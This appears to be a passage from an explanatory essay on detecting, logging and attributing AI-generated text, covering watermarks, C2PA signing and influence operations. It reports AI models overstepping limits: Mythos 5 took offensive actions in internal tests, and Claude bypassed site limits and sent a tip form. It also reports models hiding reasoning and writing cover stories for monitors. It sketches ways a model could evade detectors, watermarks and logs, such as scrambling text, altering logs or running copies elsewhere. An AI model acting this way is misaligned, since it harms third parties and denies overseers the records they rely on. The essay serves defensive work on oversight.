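Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a misbehaving model, and a detector flags every synthetic message and nothing else. If 1% of all messages are synthetic, one flagged message in 100 comes from a misbehaving model, so checking the flagged messages is worthwhile. If 90% are synthetic, the figure is one in 9,000, barely better than picking messages at random. Even a perfect detector therefore becomes less useful for finding misbehaving models as more people use AI to write their messages.

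Human writing can also serve a deceptive purpose. Most of the original material from the Social Research Center came from people in Latin America who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Johnson reports that OpenAI rated this operation 5 out of 6 for impact, although few campaigns score above 1 or 2. A perfect text detector would have correctly labeled most of the think tank's research as human, but that would not have helped an editor decide whether to trust it. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* describes another Russian operation, in which OpenAI's models wrote promotional posts but not the website's articles. It reports that a Slavic-language speaker appears to have written some of those articles before they were machine-translated.

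Learning about a model's aims requires the transcript and, ideally, the model itself. After the break-ins, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation and ran the model again. It still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. This counts against the idea that the model attacked only because it thought the targets were imaginary. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop.

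The Iranian articles are the reverse case. ChatGPT apparently did what its users asked, and the users were deceiving people. A style detector can't distinguish this from a model deceiving its operator, because the same model could write the same sentences in either case.

### If the model tries to pass as human

In the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, so the transcripts were a good record. Future models may try to conceal such evidence. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. These accounts are second-hand and anonymous, but they concern the models that outsiders can't examine.

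A model trying to pass as human could use a human forger's methods, such as imitating a known writer, with some extra advantages. In a company's email system, it could draw on thousands of messages by the colleague it was imitating, whereas Epoch AI gave its models only five passages. With internet access, it could also check its drafts against a free detector before sending them. These are inferences from what models can already do when people instruct them, and none of the incidents above involved such an attempt.

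A watermark would be harder for the model to avoid, because the operator's software adds it and the model can't switch it off from inside a conversation. But the model could break up the pattern of words that carries the watermark by passing its text through another generator, or by writing a scrambled version and running a short program to unscramble it.

Both tricks would appear in the operator's logs if the model could reach other software only through tools that the operator records. Evading a style detector this way would then leave more evidence for the operator but less for the recipient. Recipients would depend on the operator to check the logs and tell them what it found. This protection would fail if the model could alter its logs or run a copy of itself on someone else's computers.

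### Keeping samples and logs

The documented cases are a strong reason for developers to record what their internal models do. When somebody reports a suspicious message, a developer can search its records for the same text. For a long passage, an exact match is much better evidence than a detector's score, because two sources are very unlikely to produce the same 200 words independently. An exact search would miss edited or translated text, but a search for similar passages could still find some of it.

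A useful log needs the model's version, the time, the full output and every action the model took through its tools. It should also record whether the model could reach the internet, the detail Anthropic got wrong. Storing everything customers write would raise serious privacy concerns. Those concerns should be smaller for internal models, which outsiders know least about, because employees and automated tests produce most of the transcripts.

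Developers could also save a fixed set of samples from each internal version, covering several kinds of writing and media. An outside body could hold them under seal and give them to detector makers if the weights leaked. Even a small set might help, as small sets do with some image detectors. No law described earlier requires this, and developers currently decide how much outsiders see. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic signed an agreement with METR one day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute.

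*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also responded to its October findings by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. For tests, cutting access is more reliable than looking for the output afterwards. It would be impractical for models that employees use for web research, and neither records nor restrictions at law-abiding companies would help against CopyCop or a secret builder.

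### Proving that real media is real

Another approach is to authenticate genuine files, so that nobody has to recognise every fake. C2PA, the standard that OpenAI uses to label its images, can do this for photographs:

1. The camera calculates a short number, called a hash, from the picture file. Changing even one pixel gives a different hash.
2. It signs the hash with a secret key stored in the camera.
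3. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the signature is valid and the picture unchanged.
4. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed record of what it changed.

Checking a picture for a camera's signature works equally well against every generator, because the check doesn't depend on what the fake looks like. But a forger can get a signature on a fake by displaying it on a screen and photographing it with a signing camera. Most genuine pictures carry no signature, so a missing one is weak evidence of forgery.

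Signatures would have helped against some of CopyCop's methods. In July 2025 the network set up a site that impersonated the broadcaster France Télévisions and claimed that the French government had sold its controlling stake in the energy company EDF to a Ukrainian politician. If the real broadcaster signed all its articles, a browser could warn readers that this one was unsigned. Signatures would help less with an invented local newspaper, because its readers have no genuine signature to expect.

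The operators of "Bogus Bylines" would have passed such a check, because real outlets published their articles and would have signed them in good faith. Fake recordings pose another problem, because a signature can show that a recording is authentic but not that somebody never said something. The Russian operation circulated a clip in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the authorities would soon cut off water to La Paz. There was no original recording to compare it with, and the government had to issue a denial.

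Operators could apply the same idea by signing every web request their agents send. If the operator's network equipment added the signature, the model couldn't leave it out. The Philadelphia tip site could then have rejected Claude's form automatically or told Anthropic about it the same day. This is a proposal, and it would cover only operators who chose to sign.

### Tracing text to a model family

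A detector that names the company or parent model behind a text is more useful to an investigator than one that only labels the text synthetic, because it suggests who might have records. If the Philadelphia police had suspected that an AI system wrote the tip, an attribution to Claude would have given them a reason to call Anthropic. Attribution would help in the same way with an unreleased model that writes like related public models, although a short tip would give any attribution method little text to analyze.

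Attribution is least useful for private fine-tunes of open models. If CopyCop's articles matched Llama perfectly, investigators would learn that the operator had used one of the most widely downloaded models in the world, and Meta has no logs of what people do with their own copies. A match to one unusual fine-tune would be more helpful because it could connect sites that use different hosting companies, but many unrelated people may have downloaded it too.

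Attribution could blame an innocent company for text from a secretly trained model. If a state trained its own model on Claude's answers, as Anthropic accuses the developers of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 of doing, its propaganda could look like Claude's work, whether or not the state intended that. Anthropic could search its logs for the text, and a match would settle the question. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because somebody might have edited Claude's text or stolen a copy of Claude.
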